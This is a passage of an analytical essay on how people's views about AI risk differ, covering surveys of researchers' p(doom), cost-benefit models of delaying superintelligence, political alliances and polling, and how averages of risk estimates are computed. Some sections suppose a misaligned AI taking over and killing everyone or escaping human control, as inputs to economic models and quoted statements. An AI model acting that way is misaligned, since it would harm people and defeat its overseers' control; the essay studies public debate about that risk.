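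This order makes sense as a ranking of how bad people think AI is for the world. It would be a poor ranking by p(doom), because someone who thinks AI is an overvalued product has little reason to expect it to kill everyone. By that measure, Zitron probably belongs closer to LeCun than to Hinton. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter but appears next to Sacks, towards the Bloom end. If the second axis measures the amount of change, it should put Zitron far from Hinton and Musk far from people who expect modest benefits.

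A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London suggests that many researchers have worries that a single left-right axis leaves out. In June and July 2024, the team asked 4,260 AI researchers which one thing about AI worried them most and let them answer in their own words. The team then sorted 3,718 answers by hand, assigning each to up to three of 51 categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
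| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Progress slowing down | 1.0% |

These researchers' main worries don't determine where they fall between doomer and accelerationist. Someone who worries about hype thinks other people overestimate AI, while someone who worries about jobs may think other people underestimate it. Most respondents were also not hostile to the technology, since 87% thought its benefits were at least as great as its risks and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

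Researchers outside the 3.4% did not necessarily have a p(doom) near zero. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already common. Some of those who named malicious use may have had engineered pandemics in mind. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn’t tell the full story", since more people worried about alignment or control. Karanam did most of the sorting and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement. Only 7.6% of the invited researchers responded, and opinions may have changed since 2024.

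### How powerful AI will become

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) charts views on AI along two axes, neither of which measures the probability of doom. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that could slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and the time organisations need to change.

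Many AI executives are in the top-left quadrant, which represents great potential and few bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues also put some of the industry's strongest critics there. These critics focus on slowing AI's improvement because they see little else that would keep society safe. The executives and critics could be far apart on a p(doom) scale, but they agree that AI's effect on society depends mainly on what AI can do.

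The bottom-right quadrant contains people who want technology to fit existing institutions and often work to limit its use. Kapoor and colleagues place STABL, the research organisation they were launching, in the top right, where they see too little work. They expect AI to be transformative but think human and organisational change will set the pace. In one of their examples, some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether the trials could be made faster.

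The two axes may not be fully independent, because someone who expects strong bottlenecks will usually also expect AI to transform society less, at least for a while. The critics in the top left could also object to their place on the chart, because a treaty or law that slows AI development would itself be a bottleneck, and people who campaign for one evidently think institutions can still make a difference.

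How powerful people expect AI to become, or how much they expect it to change, plays some part in nearly all the maps.

| Map | Method | Result | Role of AI's expected power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bao | Survey answers, grouped statistically | Five groups | May separate the ambivalent from the indifferent |
| *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* | Author's impressions | Three camps | One reason for dismissing the risk |
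| Amadori and colleagues | Reading of public statements | Three doctrines | Separates replacement from the other two |
| 740 X accounts | Summaries by a language model, grouped with AI | Five worldviews | Separates paradigm sceptics from most others |
| Bensinger's snapshots | People's own probabilities | Twelve answers, no groups | Several separate questions |
| Doom or Bloom | Placement of public figures, with a questionnaire for visitors | Apparently two axes | Probably the "Civilizational change" axis |
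| Kapoor and colleagues | Authors' judgement | Two axes, four quadrants | Vertical axis |

The UCL survey gives some independent support for this dimension. In it, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If views formed a single line, a belief should move people towards either the doomers or the accelerationists, but believing AGI inevitable went with both worry and a wish for speed. However, the survey did not define AGI, and thinking it inevitable is not quite the same as expecting it to come soon or to be very powerful.

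People's p(doom) depends partly on how powerful they expect AI to become. Someone who thinks AI will stay weak can hardly expect it to take over the world, although they may fear that people will misuse it. Someone who expects superintelligence can put doom anywhere from near 0% to near 100%. If we plotted expected power against p(doom), people would fill something like a triangle, narrow where expected power is low and wide where it is high. We can usually infer that someone with a high p(doom) expects powerful AI, but someone with a low p(doom) may expect either weak or powerful AI.

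The number of groups on a map is less reliable, because it depends heavily on who made the map and why. Amadori and his co-authors work at Conjecture and at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. They distinguish two doctrines about superintelligence but put nearly everyone else under "replacement", from people who expect new jobs to people who expect almost nobody to have a job. O'Donovan and colleagues, who study the social effects of technology, sort those other concerns into dozens of categories but have only a handful for advanced AI. Kapoor and colleagues drew a chart that shows why their new organisation is needed.

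These choices can be sensible, since a map for comparing theories of takeover needs different detail from one for studying public concerns. But most of the mapmakers follow the same public debate, so their repeated focus on AI's power may partly reflect a shared way of describing disagreement. Only Bao derived groups statistically from people's own answers, and that survey did not ask about extinction or superintelligence.

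## Risk estimates, policy views and party politics

People usually quote a p(doom) while arguing about what companies and governments should do. But the case for slowing down also depends on how far it would lower that probability and what would be lost by it. Someone who says 50% therefore does not necessarily want stricter measures than someone who says 5%, though the experts in Field's survey who took the risk most seriously did tend to want AGI later.

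### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a government could delay superintelligence by several years. If we ignore side effects, the delay is worth its cost only if

(reduction in risk from delay) × (loss if doom occurs) > cost of delay

P(doom) does not appear in this condition. It only limits the first term, because a delay cannot remove more risk than there is. Suppose Eve puts doom at 5% and thinks a delay would give researchers time to solve most of the problem, cutting the risk to 1%. Frank puts doom at 50% but expects companies to waste the extra years, leaving the risk at 50%. Eve should accept any delay whose drawbacks are less than 4% as bad as doom, while Frank should not accept a delay with any drawbacks.

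Frank might still want a far more drastic policy than the delay Eve supports. If he thinks a permanent ban on superintelligence would cut the risk to 5%, he could accept losses from the ban of up to 45% of the loss from doom, and still vote against the delay. In a survey that covered only the delay, he would look like an accelerationist.

Values affect the other two terms. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Someone who expects superintelligence to prevent nearly all of those deaths could count them as deaths caused by a one-year delay. If only people alive today matter, and every death is equally bad, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept the same delay for a much smaller reduction, as would someone who doubts that AI will save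 many lives. A person who would not mind AI replacing humanity has little reason to accept a delay, whatever their p(doom).

### Trading risk for growth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. In the simplest version of their model, the planner chooses whether to build AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. If the planner refuses, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If the planner builds it, the AI takes over all the important decisions. With probability *p* it is misaligned and kills everyone immediately. Otherwise it serves human interests, and consumption grows much faster.

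Let *S* be the total value of the slow future and *F* the total value of the fast one. The planner should build the AI only if

(1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

The highest tolerable risk is therefore 1 − *S*/*F*. To calculate it, we need to know how much extra consumption is worth to people who already have a lot. Growiec and Prettner represent this with a number called relative risk aversion. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being approaches an upper limit. The figures below assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year and that the planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year.

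| Relative risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Two planners who both put the probability of doom at 10% would therefore make opposite decisions if one had a risk aversion of 1 and the other 1.5. (The paper's text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but its table lists a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner prefer risk aversion values above 1, in line with most estimates of how individuals behave, and conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

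The very low figures also depend on how far above subsistence people are assumed to be today. The paper's results imply that they consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. With a risk aversion of 1.5, they would already have more than 99% of the well-being that any amount of consumption could give them, so growth could add almost nothing. If they started at 50 times subsistence instead, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 9%. The model is better evidence that the tolerable risk depends on values than it is for any particular limit.

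Caring more about the future can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on when extinction would come. With a risk aversion of 1, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% raises the tolerable risk of immediate extinction from 45% to 69%, because the survivors' distant wealth counts for more. But if the AI were certain to kill everyone at some later date, the planner would require at least 85 years of rapid growth first at a 1% discount rate, compared with 42 years at 3%.

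People with similar estimates of doom may also expect very different benefits. Growiec and Prettner describe several hypothetical scenarios, each with its own probabilities that someone builds the AI, that it takes over, that it is misaligned, and that it cannot correct its goals later. When all four are 50%, the probability of doom is 19% and that of a good takeover is only 6%. Another scenario has a 15% probability of doom but a 65% probability of a good takeover. People who believed the second scenario would have much more to lose from a ban, though their p(doom) would be only four points lower.

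### What rivals would do

The planner in this model has no competitors, whereas a real company that stops may only hand the lead to another. An engineer might put the risk at 20% if a careful company builds superintelligence first, 30% if a reckless one does, and 5% if every company stops. By these estimates, the risk would rise by 10 points if the careful company alone stopped, but fall by 15 if every company did. The engineer could therefore campaign for an international pause while still working at the careful company.

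Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, defended a similar position in autumn 2026. He opposed a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), in which employees resign and warn the public if they think their company is building something catastrophic. Alexander wanted to keep open a fallback he called "plan C", in which safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make their systems safer, and release them just before less careful rivals catch up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he also continued to support a global pause.

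Mowshowitz takes the danger at least as seriously but thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone should generally stop. He expects resignations to work, and he also calls helping to build it "deontologically evil", meaning that it violates a moral duty whatever its consequences. Someone who holds this view can reject plan C without estimating whether it would lower the risk.

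Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, rejects the plan for another reason in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He compares it with openly nationalist calls for American dominance in AI. He argues that the tone differs, but in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate AI to stay ahead of the bad guys. He says he has only medium confidence in this view.

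The economics blogger Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander, although he is much less worried than either critic. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, he sees "no realistic path to AI killing us all" for at least three years. He opposes a unilateral stop because leading companies need an advantage before they can afford costly precautions, such as closer monitoring of AI systems during training. If they paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, although Decker says his views are independent.) Views on a unilateral stop seem to depend more on people's opinion of the trailing companies than on their p(doom).

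Beliefs about China have a similar effect. In his September essay on slowing frontier development, Amodei warns that China might break an agreement and gain a decisive military advantage. He therefore wants any agreement to be either fully verifiable or so limited that cheating would not be disastrous. Ronacher, who quotes this passage, sees Chinese developers as a welcome check on American ones because they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He does not expect extinction even if nobody slows down. He worries more about what the companies' products do to people, and he thinks compulsory open weights would control the pace better than an agreement between a few companies.

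### Company leaders who warn and keep building

Amodei, Altman and Musk, who all run companies that develop advanced AI, have given substantial probabilities of doom. Sceptics often conclude that the warnings are a sales pitch or an attempt to get governments to ban smaller competitors.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that experts with no ties to big companies are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 72% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

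This is good evidence that the leaders did not invent the danger, but it does not show they are right to keep building. They may think a rival would build AI more dangerously. They may also be unusually willing to gamble, as Growiec and Prettner suspect from the leaders' public statements and careers. They also have an incentive to continue, because a chief executive who stops bears much of the loss, while nearly all the benefit of a lower risk goes to other people. We could not have predicted from a high p(doom) alone whether these three would found AI companies or campaign against them.

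### A statement signed from both ends

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised a joint protest against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* complains that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the complaint about pledges refers to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

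The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as a "rare coalition". They include Soares and Irving, who both think that superintelligence may well kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open AI models, also signed, as did Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and prominent sceptic about doom. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

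Gilman places Anthropic in the "reasonable middle" of the debate, so this looks like an alliance of both ends against the centre, which should not happen if views form a single axis. However, the statement combines several complaints, and people can sign it for different reasons. A doomer may object mainly to the race and an accelerationist to the lobbying. Signatories need not believe that self-improving AI could escape human control, because the text attributes that fear to Anthropic.

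The statement also doesn't ask for a pause, a law or any other policy, and Soares and Verdon would probably disagree if it did. Their signatures show that people with almost opposite views of doom can distrust the same company, but not that they want the same AI policies from governments.

### Safety without doom

Pinker's signature is less surprising given his quarrel with Alexander that autumn. In September 2026, Alexander was annoyed by Pinker's social media posts about people who fear AI and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport. In his reply, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. But he did not deny that AI is dangerous, and he argued that doomerism may be counterproductive.

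One of Pinker's main arguments is that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He thinks doomers instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. If Pinker is right, an AI might be dangerous in the way other powerful machines are, without being able to outwit all of humanity.

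Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that his case needs only an everyday notion of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below the human level. He adds that abilities tend to go together in people and other animals, and in AI systems too, where the models that translate best also tend to be the best at writing poetry and forecasting political events. He reminds Pinker of a 2022 debate in which Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, which GPT-4 then did.

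That record supports Alexander's view of how far AI would improve. It is less relevant to Pinker's point about experiments, because a system far more intelligent than any person might still have to wait for trial results. That wait could slow a takeover but would not rule one out.

Pinker (2026) continued the quarrel in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which set out to separate AI safety from AI doom. He noted that Alexander had put the probability of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the voice of the libertarian novelist, quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". She reports that the safeguards in his essay include legal liability and payment for harm. Pinker also sees AI's dependence on people for chips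 and electricity as a form of insurance. Alexander replies that people will hand over that power themselves, and he wants limits on computing power.

Robbins's Rand tells Alexander and Pinker that they agree AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban. This overstates their agreement. She also reports that Alexander sees only two ways forward, successful alignment research or a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours, while Pinker proposes nothing of the kind.

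Pinker's position is consistent, because many safety measures have benefits unrelated to doom. If *B* is the value of the other harms a measure prevents, such as fraud and cyberattacks, the condition becomes

(reduction in risk) × (loss if doom occurs) + *B* > cost

Someone who puts doom at zero can still support a measure when *B* is large enough. Alexander sees such measures as weak because they may not reduce the first term much. Liability makes companies pay after an accident, but nobody can sue after extinction. Two people who both say they favour "AI safety" may therefore want very different laws. Their p(doom) is a better guide to which laws they want than to whether they want any.

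### Left and right online

A comparison of social media posts in 2025 found that neither the left nor the right worried more about all of AI's effects. Two participants in the fellowship that produced the map of X accounts collected about 500,000 posts from Bluesky, whose users lean left, and 70,000 from Truth Social, whose users lean right. A language model then extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each platform.

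Bluesky users were more hostile to AI than Truth Social users, but fewer of them seemed to expect doom. The model classified 64% of the claims on Bluesky as "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social. Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype and ridiculed the idea that it might threaten humanity. Some Truth Social users also thought it was hype, but others discussed superintelligence seriously and cited Yudkowsky and Soares in good faith.

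Users of both platforms distrusted technology billionaires and feared surveillance and deepfakes. They disagreed about using AI themselves, which people on Bluesky often treated as a moral failing. They disagreed most predictably about anything involving President Trump's AI policy.

These results describe two small communities rather than the American left and right. Each platform had about two million daily users, and both attract people who left Twitter for political reasons. The Truth Social sample was smaller, and the researchers filtered the Bluesky posts more heavily, which may have exaggerated the difference in tone. The language model sometimes misclassified sarcasm as sincere opinion. Because the percentages are of claims rather than people, a few prolific users could have influenced them.

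### Has the left disengaged?

In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that the American left as a movement has refused to take AI seriously. He quotes four left-leaning magazines, including *The Nation* and *The New Republic*, that all describe language models as machines that calculate or rearrange text without understanding it. He traces this view to Emily Bender, whose 2021 paper with Gebru and two others called such models "stochastic parrots". His main exception is Bernie Sanders, who has warned about AI's dangers, but he considers Sanders isolated on the left. He also quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-term future.

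One possible reply is that Kagan-Kans's evidence comes mainly from writers, podcasters and academics, who may not represent left-wing voters. Another is that many people on the left are active on AI, but on surveillance, working conditions and data centres rather than superintelligence. A third is that Bender and her followers do address how powerful AI will become, and they expect it to stay weak. Their view is much harder to defend now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but even if they are mistaken, they have not ignored the subject.

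The accelerationists with the most influence in Washington work with a Republican White House, so even if Kagan-Kans is correct, it does not follow that the right has become the party of doomers.

### What voters think

Polls suggest that ordinary Republicans and Democrats are about equally uneasy about AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats (including independents who lean towards each party) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The gap was much wider in Pew's 2021 survey of 10,260 adults, when the figures were 45% and 31%.

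Large majorities in both parties also favour regulation. Gallup asked 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025 whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Among Democrats, 88% said it should, as did 79% of Republicans. The wording may have raised support, because few people object to safety and data security, and Gallup did not specify how much slower development would be.

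The parties differ more over whether they trust the government to regulate AI. In another Pew survey in 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do so effectively. Trump, a Republican, was president, so this gap may reflect opinions of him more than opinions of AI.

None of these questions mentions extinction. Reuters/Ipsos came closer in May 2023, when it asked 4,415 adults whether AI could threaten the future of humanity. 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 agreed that it could, compared with 60% of Biden's voters. The difference is modest, and in the opposite direction from what we would expect if fear of AI were a left-wing cause. But the poll predates most of the political conflict over AI, and someone who agrees that AI *could* threaten humanity might have a p(doom) of 1% or 90%.

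### Alliances and money

The most prominent cross-party alliance formed in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a statement on superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

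The call for a ban on superintelligence is better evidence of agreement on policy than the protest against Anthropic, because the signatories asked for something specific. They may still have had different reasons, since a ban appeals to people who fear extinction, people who fear mass unemployment and people who dislike the power of technology companies. The two statements also attracted different allies. Verdon, an accelerationist, could sign a complaint about Anthropic, but a ban would stop the development of technology that accelerationists want.

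Industry donors have not treated AI as one party's issue either. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, has more than $100 million from backers who include Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict regulation and has separate affiliates for supporting Republicans and Democrats. Public First Action, to which Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026, supports candidates from both parties who favour stronger safeguards. Companies often give to both parties to have allies whoever wins, so these donations are weak evidence of what politicians believe. But if only one party opposed regulation, the industry would have much less reason to fund the other.

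### Signs of polarisation

Politicians and activists have shown some signs of dividing along party lines since Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of posts on X accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or "globalist" causes. He argues that industry insiders and political groups amplified these accusations, which have since influenced several politicians and the White House. Johnston runs a group that campaigns against AI companies and signed the protest against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer. However, the accusations are public, and they give Republicans a partisan reason, unrelated to the probability of doom, to dismiss warnings about AI.

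Voters show little sign of the same division. Concern in the two parties converged between 2021 and 2025, and the local ballots of November 2026 went heavily against data centres. Polarisation therefore seems to be growing among people active in politics but not, so far, among the public.

Voters may later follow their political leaders on this issue. If Converse was right that people learn from political leaders which opinions go together, a lasting campaign to present AI safety as a left-wing cause could make Republican voters less worried, whatever happens to the technology. But some Republican leaders, including Bannon and Senator Hawley, distrust AI companies, so for now Republican voters are hearing two different messages about what a conservative should think.

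## What counts as the centre of the range

People who call an estimate of p(doom) moderate usually mean that it lies near the middle of other people's estimates. But there are several ways to measure the middle, such as the mean and the median, and for p(doom) they can give very different results. The middle also depends on whose estimates we include.

### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

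odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

A probability of 10% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9 (0.1 / 0.9). The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, even odds have log-odds of 0, odds of 10 to 1 have 1, and odds of 1 to 10 have −1.

Log-odds show differences that are hard to see on a percentage scale. In percentages, estimates of 0.1% and 1% are almost next to each other, while 50% and 91% are far apart. In log-odds the two gaps are about the same size, because the odds increase roughly tenfold in each.

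### Four centres for five people

Suppose five people give the following estimates of doom, all in answer to the same question.

| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 2.00 |

The median is the third of the five estimates, 10%. The mean is their sum divided by five, or 32%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is the fifth root of their product. This is the same as averaging the log-odds. The average here is −3.95 / 5, or −0.79, which corresponds to odds of about 0.16 to 1 and a probability of 14%. The midpoint of the scale is 50% regardless of the estimates.

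Someone who says 20% is therefore more worried than the centre if we use the median or the pooled odds, but less worried if we use the mean.

Now suppose that two more people join the group, and both say 0.1%.

| Centre | Five people | Seven people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 10% | 1% |
| Mean | 32% | 23% |
| Pooled odds | 14% | 3.6% |
| Midpoint of the scale | 50% | 50% |

Adding two people to the original five lowers the median from 10% to 1%, even though none of the five has changed their mind. The person who says 10% was in the middle of the group and is now the third most worried of seven.

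The methods also react differently to extreme answers. If the most sceptical of the original five says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the median stays at 10% and the mean at 32%, but the pooled figure falls from 14% to 3.9%. If that person says zero, the pooled figure is zero too, even though someone else in the group says 99%. Anyone who pools odds therefore has to replace zeros with some small number first. When a quarter of the group answers zero, using one in a million rather than one in a thousand divides the pooled odds by 5.6.

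### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted centre of expert opinion is a median of 5%, from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 the team invited people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in the previous year, and 738 took part. In 2023 it invited about 20,000 people who had published in any of six conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded.

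The team asked about extreme outcomes in two ways. It asked all respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). It also asked each respondent one of several more direct questions, chosen at random, about AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

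| Question | Year | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad long-run effect, if such machines exist | 2022 | 5% | 48% |
| The same question | 2023 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 2023 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 2023 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 41% |

Researchers gave widely different answers, although newspapers reported the 2023 result as researchers believing in a 5% chance of extinction. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of zero, while 48% gave them at least 10%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the plain extinction question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%, and that the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

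Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, but the mean fell by more than a third, from 14% to 9%. Whether researchers appear to have become less worried therefore depends on which average is reported.

A median can also jump when hardly anyone changes their mind, because most people answer in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the plain extinction question gave at least 10%. If another 4% of them had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled.

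AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and this is probably the survey of 1,580 researchers that Scott Alexander cited. More than half of them gave at least a 10% chance, so the median was at least 10%, which is at least twice the 2023 median for the plain question. But the share of researchers giving 10% or more may have risen by only a few points.

Opinion may have moved further since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, only 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. The two questions differ, but the 5% median is now three years old, and treating it as the centre of expert opinion today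 is risky.

### Objections to the surveys

Some researchers think the surveys exaggerate how worried the field is. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions were written from a doomer's perspective, and he objected to being told to assume that machines will surpass people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction or what it would be able to do.

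Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the general question but not to the direct questions, whose medians were at least as high. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for other disasters.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She collects them because people often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that many are. This is a good defence of the survey as a description of opinion, since it can find the centre of what researchers believe even if they are all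 wrong.

She also defends her methods against those of O'Donovan's team, noting that only about 4% of the people they invited ended up in their results, compared with 15% for hers. (The 7.6% response rate that O'Donovan and colleagues give includes people who started the questionnaire but did not finish it.)

Other critics think the respondents were unrepresentative. AI Impacts has received money from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on existential risk. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that the survey leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. Many researchers there regard talk of extinction as a distraction, so including them might lower the median. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates.

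The main worry is that people who fear AI were more willing to respond. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who started the survey reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Only 10.3% said they had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about these effects only a little, or hardly at all, gave the same median of 5%.

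These checks make a large bias unlikely, but a fairly small one could still move the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. With a 15% response rate, the median for everyone invited would be below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents held the same view, a gap of only nine percentage points. With a gap that size, almost half of the field would still give at least 5%.

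### Forecasters and other groups

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, mentioned earlier, shows how much the centre depends on who is in the group. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. They included superforecasters, specialists in particular dangers, and people who study existential risk in general. Grace and colleagues give the medians for one question, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

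| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The general experts' median is more than 12 times the superforecasters'. A median for the whole tournament would therefore depend on how many people of each kind the institute invited. Superforecasters were slightly more than half of the respondents, and with fewer of them the overall median would probably have been higher. Shendruk also notes that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%, a spread the medians don't show.

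The confidence intervals show how much each median might have changed with a different sample of similar people. The AI experts' interval is especially wide, and it isn't clear that they were all experts. According to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), the organisers invited Zach Stein-Perlman, who later helped write up the AI Impacts surveys, as an AI expert when he was not one. This shows that "AI expert" can mean different things in different studies, though one mistaken invitation doesn't discredit the group.

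These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts. The tournament asked only about extinction by 2100, so its medians should be lower even if both groups had the same beliefs. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, and superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

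Groups that choose to spend time on AI risk have much higher centres. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes its forecasters as roughly junior AI professionals. On a question much like AI Impacts' general one, three quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 38% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a mean of 50.5% before the talk, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers, who answered a slightly different question.

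A person who puts the probability of doom at 10% is therefore an alarmist among superforecasters, slightly above the middle among the researchers of 2023, and a sceptic at the Harvard event.

### Three ways to reach the middle

People can arrive at a middling estimate, such as about 10%, because they are unsure, because they hold strong views that offset each other, or because they want to sound reasonable.

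Gina is unsure about all three steps described earlier (someone builds dangerously powerful AI, it is misaligned, and a catastrophe follows). She gives each a probability of 46%, and these multiply to about 10%. Ben, from the earlier example, is almost certain that someone will build such AI but thinks it will probably be aligned. Hugo has no opinion about any of the steps. He looked at the five estimates of 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 99% and chose the middle one.

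New evidence would make their estimates diverge. If an experiment convinced everyone that such an AI has a 90% chance of being misaligned, Gina's estimate would rise to 19% and Ben's to 60%. Hugo would wait to see what other people said. If two more sceptics joined the discussion, Hugo would lower his estimate to 1%, but Gina and Ben would have no reason to change theirs unless the sceptics had new arguments.

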